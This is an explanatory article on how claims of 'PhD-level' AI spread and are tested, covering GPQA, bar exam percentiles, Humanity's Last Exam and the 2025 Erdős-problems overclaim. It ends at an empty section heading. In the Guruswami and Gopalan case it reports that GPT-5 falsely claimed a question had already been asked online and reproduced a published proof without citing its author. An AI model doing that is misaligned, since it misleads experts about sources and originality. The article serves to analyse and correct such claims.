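# Claims that AI can solve PhD-level problems: how they spread and how they are tested

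## What "PhD-level" means when it is said of an AI

"PhD-level" is a label that AI companies have used since 2024 to suggest that a model knows or reasons as well as a person with a doctorate. The best-known use dates from August 6, 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and answers questions in writing). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). At the launch, Altman went a little further, saying that GPT-3 was like a high school student, GPT-4 was maybe like a college student, and GPT-5 was "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything" (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*).

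The label "PhD-level" can mislead because a doctorate certifies several things at once. Someone who holds one has passed exams, read the literature of a field, discovered something new, and kept at it for years. These abilities tend to come together in people, so a listener who hears of one can fairly assume the rest, but AI models have acquired them at different times.

### Where the phrase came from

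Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the term before Altman did, in a talk at Dartmouth College's engineering school on June 8, 2024. The school's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), reports that she forecast PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the coming years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*, when asked for a date she answered "A year and a half, let's say", which pointed to the end of 2025. The words "for specific tasks" made this a much smaller claim than Altman's, and one that almost any success would satisfy. Like Altman, Murati ranked models by level of schooling, with GPT-3 as a toddler and GPT-4 as a smart high school student. Altman later ranked both models higher, which suggests that neither ranking was based on measurement.

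The following month a critic in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, complained that "PhD-level" apparently meant only a higher score on 448 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's announcement of its model o1 on September 12, 2024 supported this guess. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) put o1 above "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a test of graduate-level physics, biology and chemistry. The same post said the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD holder should be able to solve. Headlines left out this limit, including Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s new o1 models push AI to PhD-level intelligence*.

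Elon Musk made a bolder claim on July 9, 2025, when he presented Grok 4, a model from his company xAI. On academic questions, he said, it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) also reports his concessions that Grok 4 might at times lack common sense and had not yet discovered new physics. The presentation relied on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many subjects. Engadget gives scores of around 40% for Grok 4 and over 50% for a version in which several copies of the model work together, which were high for the time. But a model can get half of such an exam right and still be weaker than a doctorate holder in one of its subjects, so an overall score cannot support the claim of "no exceptions".

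Some industry leaders reject the description. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the talk of PhD-level AI "nonsense" in 2025. He argued that current systems lacked the reasoning capabilities of great human scientists, Tangermann reports in Futurism.

### What the phrase could mean

Hassabis and Altman may have disagreed about the models, or only about what "PhD-level" means. In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow tries to define the phrase in a way that can be tested. He sets knowledge aside, since anyone can look facts up, and asks for the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Faculty in many doctoral programs already test this by giving a candidate a list of papers and later asking questions about them.

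Fortnow tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the method is optimal and the other that it is not, but they use different senses of "optimal". The answers were more technical than Fortnow would have liked but would likely have passed. The trial was small, with only two papers and one examiner. A commenter pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the apparent contradiction easier to handle.

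According to Fortnow, GPT-5 passed the oral exam but was still not a researcher. A PhD requires significant original research, and Fortnow had been unable to get any model to make real progress on an open question. One reader wanted to call a system PhD-level only if a supervisor could direct it to write a thesis. The supervisor would give it a paper and ask for a more general result, and the system would ask the questions a bright student would ask, then write up a new theorem that a respectable journal would publish. Another reader thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good student over a 30-minute conversation, but fell short because it could not work on one problem for months.

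Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, thinks the whole classification is misguided. In a passage quoted on the data visualization blog FlowingData, Wilke says that a PhD requires tenacity, not exceptional intelligence, and a model can presumably keep working for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Wilke found that models lacked the ability to reason and self-reflect, to build an accurate picture of a research topic and correct it over time, and most of all to deal with facts that few people have met or written about. If Wilke is right, a better exam score brings a model hardly any closer to a PhD, because somebody already knows the answer to every exam question.

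GPT-5 would pass by Fortnow's definition and fail by Wilke's. Both could agree on every fact about the model.

### Four kinds of task

Asking what kind of task a model did is more useful than asking whether the model is PhD-level. People use "PhD-level" for four different kinds of task, which differ in who knows the answer beforehand and in how anyone can tell that the model got it right.

GPQA consists of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, so marking takes no judgment. In 2024, o1 scored 78% on the hardest part of the test, while PhD holders scored just under 70%, according to figures reprinted by Human Progress. The questions are hard, but most of the knowledge they require is in print.

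An *unpublished problem* is a research problem whose author knows the solution but has never made it public, so a model cannot recall the answer. The problem is still known to be solvable, because a person has solved it with the methods available at the time. One example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for testing AI and whose answers they withheld. As in an exam, each problem has a definite answer, which a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the 2026 model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4.

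An *open problem*, one that nobody is known to have solved, may have no solution within reach. It also has no stored answer to compare with, so someone has to check the argument itself. The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was open until September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution that Fortnow, in Computational Complexity (2026), called "an incredible accomplishment". Most open problems are far less famous. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a great many questions, some of which had drawn little effort from anybody. The project behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, lists proofs of previously open Erdős problems, by people and AI together, among its news for January 2026. Calling a problem open doesn't tell readers how many people had seriously tried to solve it, which is often more informative.

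The *job of a researcher* includes all of this and much that no problem set contains, such as choosing the question, noticing that a result looks wrong, and deciding what a reader needs to know. It also includes planning a research project, one of the tasks on which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models in *We tried to automate Epoch*, at their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do, and the group judged the results by the standard it applies to human work.

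An AI's success at one kind of task is not enough to show that it can do others, though it is easy to assume so. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) uses the bar exam to explain why. A student who does well on it will probably make a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding needed to pass the exam carries over to the work. A language model with the same score has shown that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. The article is right that the score alone does not establish the wider ability. The score does not rule it out either, so that ability has to be tested directly.

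### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark*, such as GPQA, is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that testers use to compare AI models. A *demonstration* is a published success, chosen after the fact, that shows an AI system has done something at least once. In a *systematic evaluation*, the organizers fix the tasks, budget and scoring in advance and report both failures and successes.

A demonstration usually lacks a *denominator*, the number of problems or attempts that produced the reported successes. The Lean project's news also mentions that a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates. The denominator there is 12, so the success rate is two thirds. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026,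 but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems that the models attempted.

*Contamination* means that a test's questions or answers, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. It can raise a score without any gain in ability, because the model may reproduce an answer from that material instead of working it out.

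Two more terms concern the conditions of a test. A *harness* is software around a model that calls it many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. *Elicitation* is the wider word, for the prompts, tools, time and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The effect can be large. OpenAI gave o1 the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States:

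| How o1 arrived at its answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each problem | 74% |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| The best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

All of these are o1's scores on the same exam. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored higher than about half of them. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold medal threshold.

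A model looks weaker than it is when testers do too little to draw out its abilities, and they cannot easily tell when this has happened. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that an early version of o1 did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the new model's capabilities.

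*Lean* is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. In one project described on the Lean website, AI systems write the code for a library of mathematics and the kernel checks the proofs, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. People still have to make sure that the formal statement being proved means what mathematicians mean by it.

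### Wrong in both directions

An *overclaim* is a public statement that puts a model's ability higher than the evidence does, and an *underclaim* is one that puts it lower. Altman's "expert in anything" was an overclaim, as OpenAI's own launch figures show. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* rates the model as comparable to or better than experts in "roughly half the cases", on tasks from more than 40 occupations and with reasoning effort set high. This result is easy to underrate, because an average expert compared with a colleague would also do better only about half the time. It was a strong result for the tasks tested, but it had no bearing on the many topics that OpenAI had not tested.

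The comments under Fortnow's 2025 post contain examples of the underclaim. One reader argued that a language model handles pieces of text and never concepts, that it therefore cannot understand multiplication or reason about rotations, and that it was "insane" to say such models solve mathematical problems. Another thought that the quality of the models had mostly leveled off. The first argument was bolder, because it ruled out in principle what OpenAI's system did with the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year later. Fortnow, more careful, wrote that language models for the most part had not reached original research, with a "yet" in brackets. That was fair in September 2025, but repeating it now without the date is an underclaim.

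As of December 2026, AI far exceeds a typical PhD holder at some tasks and falls short of a competent employee at others. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, calls such uneven ability "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term Mowshowitz (2026) repeats in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of Anthropic's latest public model, Claude Fable 5.2. In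 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried that model and five others on ordinary tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

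## How a test score becomes a claim about expertise

In September 2024, OpenAI's model o1 scored higher on GPQA than a group of people with PhDs, and many readers concluded that o1 was "PhD-level". That conclusion depends on four assumptions: the questions are a fair sample of the field, the comparison with people is fair, a model that picks the right answer from a list could also have produced it, and success on such questions carries over to the work that people with PhDs do.

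### How GPQA came about

David Rein and seven colleagues at New York University and Anthropic released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a web search was not supposed to be enough to answer the questions. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Another expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a further expert tried the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted use of the web, spending over half an hour per question on average.

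The experts chose the right answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, where blind guessing would give 25%. Many of the experts' errors were mistakes on hard questions rather than disputes about the answer, and excluding the clear mistakes raises their score to 74%. GPT-4, the best OpenAI model at the time, scored 39%.

Companies usually quote GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts agreed on and most outsiders got wrong. Rein and colleagues wanted questions with reliable answers that a clever outsider cannot find, for research on how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Ranking models against PhD holders is a different use, and OpenAI had to recruit its own experts for it. Those experts scored just under 70%, and OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1 when it answered each question once. OpenAI did not claim that o1 was better than a PhD holder in every respect.

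### What the questions cover

GPQA covers three sciences, so its scores cannot support claims about "any topic" or "every subject". Its questions are not a random sample of those sciences either, because the selection favored questions that outsiders get wrong and that have one defensible answer. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a post on the blog From the New World, objects to companies presenting GPQA as a test of reasoning. It argues that if generalists cannot solve the questions, the questions must be testing very specialized knowledge.

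A question can require both, though, and OpenAI's figures suggest that many of these questions do. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, but had not trained its older model, GPT-4o, to do this.

| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 77.3% |

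o1 gained 33 points in physics and under 8 in biology. This would make sense if the new training mostly improved reasoning and the physics questions required the most reasoning. The table also shows that physics raised o1's average considerably. In chemistry and biology, o1 scored no higher than the PhD holders did on the test as a whole. OpenAI gave no separate scores for its chemists and biologists, so the announcement doesn't show whether o1 beat them in their own subjects.

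### Whom the model beat

The experts' 65% comes from the full set of questions, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints it beside the models' scores on Diamond. LabIndex, an unsigned online index of benchmarks, gives an expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond, and o1 scored lower than that. The 81.3% overstates the experts' ability, because questions were included in Diamond only if the experts agreed on them. The people OpenAI recruited had no part in selecting the questions, so they make a fairer comparison, but OpenAI didn't say how many there were, how long they had or what incentive they had to do well.

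With only 198 questions, chance also matters. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, o1's score has a margin of error of about six points in either direction, and the human score has a similar margin. The model's lead of seven or eight points was therefore only suggestive.

Artificial Analysis gives a later model, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 96.3% on *GPQA Diamond*, far above every human score. Vals AI has archived its page for the test and stopped running it on new models because the leading ones already score so close to the maximum.

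In an earlier case, the choice of comparison group changed the result far more. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of that figure. OpenAI had not cited one, and the organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The people who ran the simulation had mentioned the 90th percentile in a footnote to a draft paper, citing online charts.

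GPT-4's score of about 298 out of 400 is near the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, but at about the 68th on a chart for the July exam. The February percentile is higher because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers.

July candidates include repeaters as well, so Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates. The estimate assumes that their scores follow a bell curve around the known mean of 287.6. To find the spread of the curve, Martínez used New York's pass mark and pass rate in the formula

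σ = (x − μ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the observed share of candidates would fail. On the resulting curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of 100 candidates, then, 69 pass, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69, or 45%. (The article's abstract has 48%.)

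| GPT-4's approximate percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers behind the original figure reject Martínez's conclusion. But the argument about February candidates is hard to answer, since few people who read "top 10% of test takers" will picture a group full of people who failed last time. The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. It scored 158 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 from the essays to reach 270, and its graders gave it 140. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was enormous by any measure.

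GPT-4's percentile also depended on the prompt. When simply asked to answer, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that half of the exam. A model's percentile therefore needs to be reported with both the comparison group and the prompt.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

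Multiple choice rewards guessing, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that a candidate knows the answers to a share *k* of GPQA's questions and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest. The expected score *s* is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4s − 1)/3.

By this formula, o1's 77% corresponds to knowing about 70% of the answers, the PhD holders' 70% to knowing 60%, and the outsiders' 34% to knowing 12%. o1's lead over the PhD holders grows slightly after the correction, so guessing doesn't explain it.

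Test-takers seldom guess blindly on multiple-choice questions. They rule out options, or try each one to see whether it fits the problem. People and models see the same options, so comparing their scores is unfair only if models are better at using the options this way. But having options limits what either score can show about research, where nobody supplies a list that is sure to contain the answer.

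The bar exam allows a rough comparison of the two skills, since half of it is writing. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile in multiple choice and the 15th in essays, but the essay figure is uncertain. Bar examiners train their graders, give them a detailed guide to each question and have them practice on the same essays until their marks agree. GPT-4's graders were lawyers from the research team, who compared its essays with model answers from Maryland that had no published scores, and at first they knew which essays were the AI's. Martínez concludes that the essay score has too little support to rank GPT-4 against people. This applies to the 15th percentile as much as to the 90th.

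### From questions to work

None of GPQA's questions is a piece of scientific work, so the test does not measure whether success on it carries over to such work. Scientists who tried o1 at the time had mixed impressions. According to Human Progress, Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, said that the o1 models had ended a year and a half of disappointing progress in chatbots' support for scientific tasks. White also thought that o1's output still needed close checking, and that it suited experts better than novices, who would not notice when a laboratory protocol was "bunk". A person with a PhD in chemistry is expected to notice such errors. Later trials of AI in real use are better evidence than any exam on whether test success carries over to scientific work.

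GPQA is still a useful test. Even with web access and plenty of time, skilled non-specialists scored 31 points below the experts, so the test does measure something that people get from specialist training and not from a search engine. Because the questions and answers are fixed, anyone can repeat the measurement, and Epoch AI does so, comparing the scores that companies report with its own runs. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 on the same questions was a sign of real progress, and a reader who dismissed it as trivia would have been poorly prepared to predict the next two years. GPQA supports a claim such as "answers hard, specialized science questions at least as accurately as people with PhDs". That claim becomes misleading when people leave out the part about answering questions and say only that a model matches people with PhDs.

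### Construct validity

Psychologists have worried about the gap between test scores and abilities since at least the 1950s. They cannot observe a trait such as intelligence directly, so they measure it through a test and then have to show that the test is a good stand-in. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If it is low, a high score may be irrelevant to the claim people want to make.

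The term covers several narrower checks. A test has content validity if its questions represent all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

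In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to find out how carefully designers treat the problem. The team, led from the University of Oxford, started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out articles without a suitable benchmark, leaving 522, and human reviewers removed another 77.

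For each remaining article, one of 29 experts filled in a questionnaire about the ability the designers wanted to measure, the task they chose, the scoring, and the claims they based on the results. Large shares of the articles fell short.

| Shortcoming | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No complete real-world task | over 90% |
| No estimate of uncertainty or statistical test | 84% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 69% |
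| No comparison with human performance | 68% |
| No evidence that the test measures what it should | 47% |
| No definition of the ability in question | 22% |
| Questions only from readily available datasets | 12% |

Even when designers defined the ability they were testing, almost half of their definitions were open to dispute, such as those of "harmlessness". Nearly every article had at least one weakness.

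These figures describe what benchmark designers reported. A benchmark can be a good measure even if its designers didn't argue for its validity in the article, so the 47% is not a count of invalid tests. The coding also involved judgment, and when two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out many tests that make headlines, including those that companies release without peer review. GPQA appeared at a conference outside the six in the sample, and Humanity's Last Exam came out after the review's cutoff. By the same criteria, GPQA would do better than most benchmarks on human comparison, since it has scores for experts and outsiders, but no better than most on real-world tasks.

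Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test designers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, examine the weaknesses of any material they reuse, prepare for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyze the models' errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure. Questions reused from an exam may not be representative. The AIME, the high school mathematics exam on which OpenAI tested o1, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model copes with large numbers. Designers should analyze errors because a model may fail a reasoning test by putting its answers in the wrong format, in which case the score partly measures formatting.

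Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of grade school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time, and less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning". Calling a model PhD-level because of its GPQA score similarly extends a result on specific questions to a broader ability.

### A harder exam

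By early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on many older benchmarks, so those tests were no longer useful for comparing them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI set out to write a final academic exam for AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions supplied the questions, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize fund. The 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from the anatomy of hummingbirds to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. About three quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest offer at least five options, so guessing helps much less than on GPQA.

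Before human review, the organizers gave each question to several leading AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They kept a question with an exact answer only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, since it could have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions and selected the best. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution if checking it would take more than five minutes, and some wrong answers got through.

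The filter makes the first scores easy to misread. In early 2025 o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%, but it was one of the models used to screen the questions, so it had already failed nearly all of them once. Its 8% came largely from chance variation between attempts. Reading that score as "AI knows 8% of what experts know" would understate AI's knowledge because of how the questions were selected. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero mean little. Their results include no human score, and no single person could supply one across a hundred subjects.

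The organizers also had each model state how confident it was in every answer. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it states 50% confidence. For o1, the calibration error, or typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 83 percentage points. Part of this also comes from the filter, which favors questions that mislead models. Still, a specialist who gets a hard question wrong often knows the answer is uncertain, and o1 mostly gave no sign of such doubt.

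Phan and colleagues stated in advance that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, along with up-to-date scientific knowledge. It would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own, because the exam consists of structured problems. They thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the version of Grok 4 that combined several copies of the model did so in July of that year.

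Scores kept rising in 2026, though under varying conditions. An online summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% from reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, with known sources about the exam blocked. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 53% in a test by Artificial Analysis, despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions.

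The rise from 8% to 64.7% therefore reflects both better models and the use of tools. Tools added only about 8 points for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the gain came from better models. Even without tools, Mythos Preview correctly answered more than half of a set of questions chosen because the leading models of 2024 had failed them, and most of those questions are not multiple choice. This is much stronger evidence of expert knowledge than o1's GPQA score, but it covers only questions that someone else has already thought of, worded clearly and answered.

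## How a claim spreads and how it is corrected

Over about a week in October 2025, OpenAI's staff turned a true claim, that GPT-5 had found old papers solving ten of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems, into the false claim that GPT-5 had solved them itself. People repeated each other in looser words and dropped a qualification each time, but nobody seems to have made anything up.

### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

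Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs erdosproblems.com, which lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339 on the site, and it looked too easy to have stayed open for so long. In earlier cases like this, Sawhney had usually searched Google until a forgotten solution turned up. This time, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which gave a reference.

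The problem is about sets of whole numbers for which every large enough number is a sum of at most *r* members. The square numbers are such a set, with *r* = 4. Erdős and a co-author asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly *r* different members must make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers. They asked this in a 100-page paper full of other problems. Roughly 700 later works cite that paper, so finding the answer by hand would have meant sorting through hundreds of works.

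Over the weekend of October 11, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the find on X. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes the post, in which he called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search". He put "solved" in quotation marks and wrote that the model had done it "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", which made it clear that this was not a new proof.

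Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, to try every problem that Bloom's site listed as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), they gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. On X, Sellke reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven more. The post was accurate, but it shortened the earlier warning to the words "listed as", which help only readers who know how the list works.

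On Friday, October 17, Bubeck posted again, this time without the joke about a 20-year-old solution. The AI critic Gary Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people viewed this post. The post relied on the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either working them out or looking them up.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, resolved the ambiguity incorrectly when he wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had "been open for decades". Sellke's phrase "listed as open" described the problems' status on Bloom's website. Weil's wording meant that no one had solved them, so "found" could only mean that GPT-5 had worked out the answers.

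Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on the website only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", and GPT-5 had found references he had not known about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote "this is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*, Weil admitted that he had misunderstood Sellke's post and deleted the claim. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that other OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized.

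Bubeck deleted the second post too, and said that people had misunderstood it. Marcus did not believe him. The first post, six days earlier, supports both of them. It shows that Bubeck did not plan to pass off a literature search as a proof, but also that he knew exactly what GPT-5 had done. This makes the vaguer wording of the second post harder to excuse, as The Decoder also points out. In a longer explanation that Marcus quotes, Bubeck conceded that the posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

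A month later, a paper with Bubeck as first named author worded the claim correctly. It credits GPT-5 with locating "previously published solutions" to ten problems and partial progress in existing papers on ten others (the posts gave eleven). It also defines "open" in practice as roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open in this sense.

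### Why the correction took hours

This claim met an objection within hours, which is rare for false claims about AI, because Bloom kept the list of problems it referred to and could say with authority what "open" meant there. The claim was also easy to check. Someone had to find out whether an earlier paper had solved each of the ten numbered problems, but didn't have to rerun GPT-5 or judge a difficult proof.

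Rivals' comments, "embarrassing" from Hassabis and a pun, added nothing to Bloom's explanation, but eWeek, Nusca, Sherwood News and The Decoder all quote Hassabis. The head of one AI company mocking another is certainly news, while a mathematician correcting an executive on X may not be. Competition gives AI companies a reason to exaggerate, but here it also helped the correction reach more people.

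A smaller case that Christmas suggests that the list's readers can catch an error even when no rival takes an interest. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333 and wrote that, as far as he and a friend knew, it was the first time a language model had resolved an unsolved Erdős problem entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that another user pointed out within a few hours that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto, describing himself as "someone who has fallen for this twice now", asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

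Even careful people have mistaken a solved problem for an open one. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 397. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem already had a solution, because it had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The proof was correct, but the same mathematics could be reported under two very different headlines, "AI solves open Erdős problem" or "AI solves a competition question from 2012".

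The October episode did improve the list. Bloom, Terence Tao and others also began to note on a problem's page when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a published solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a note a "soft certificate" that the problem is open. It is soft because a model can miss a paper, but it is better evidence than one mathematician's memory.

### When the correction overshoots

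People who repeated the correction also dropped qualifications. The Decoder changed Bloom's "misrepresentation" to "misinterpretation", a milder word that shifts some of the blame to readers. Most of the changes, however, made OpenAI look worse. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, concluded that all ChatGPT seemed to have done was "copy someone else's homework". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

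Olson's last three words are wrong, since GPT-5 gave references to other people's papers. The search wasn't trivial, either. The solution to problem 1043 was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general result in the vocabulary of a different topic, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and identified the short step that turns it into partial progress on Erdős's. Most of this account comes from people at OpenAI or working with them, but the references are public. Bloom, who had no reason to praise OpenAI that week, called the model's literature searching "already useful and impressive enough".

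The charge of copying fits another case much better. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, and a false claim that one of them had already asked the question online, the model produced a proof of a lower bound. They worked out a matching construction themselves and thought they had a new theorem. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years before, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's argument without citing him. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro the question from scratch, it cited Alon's paper. Bubeck and colleagues call this "a cautionary tale". The danger is greater than in Weil's case because the people misled were experts on the question and there was no public list that could have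 corrected them.

By November 2025, the description "only a search engine" was also becoming outdated. Bubeck and colleagues report that Sawhney and Sellke settled problem 848 by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from commenters on Bloom's site. Olson had concluded that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". An argument about one executive's careless post could not support such a broad forecast, and seven months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture.

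In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom recalls publishing a list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems" in April 2026, because AI's successes with much easier problems had led some people to assume that all of Erdős's questions were trivial ones that nobody had tried. The list included the unit distance problem. Bloom expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, and was surprised that it took only a month.

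### Tao's record

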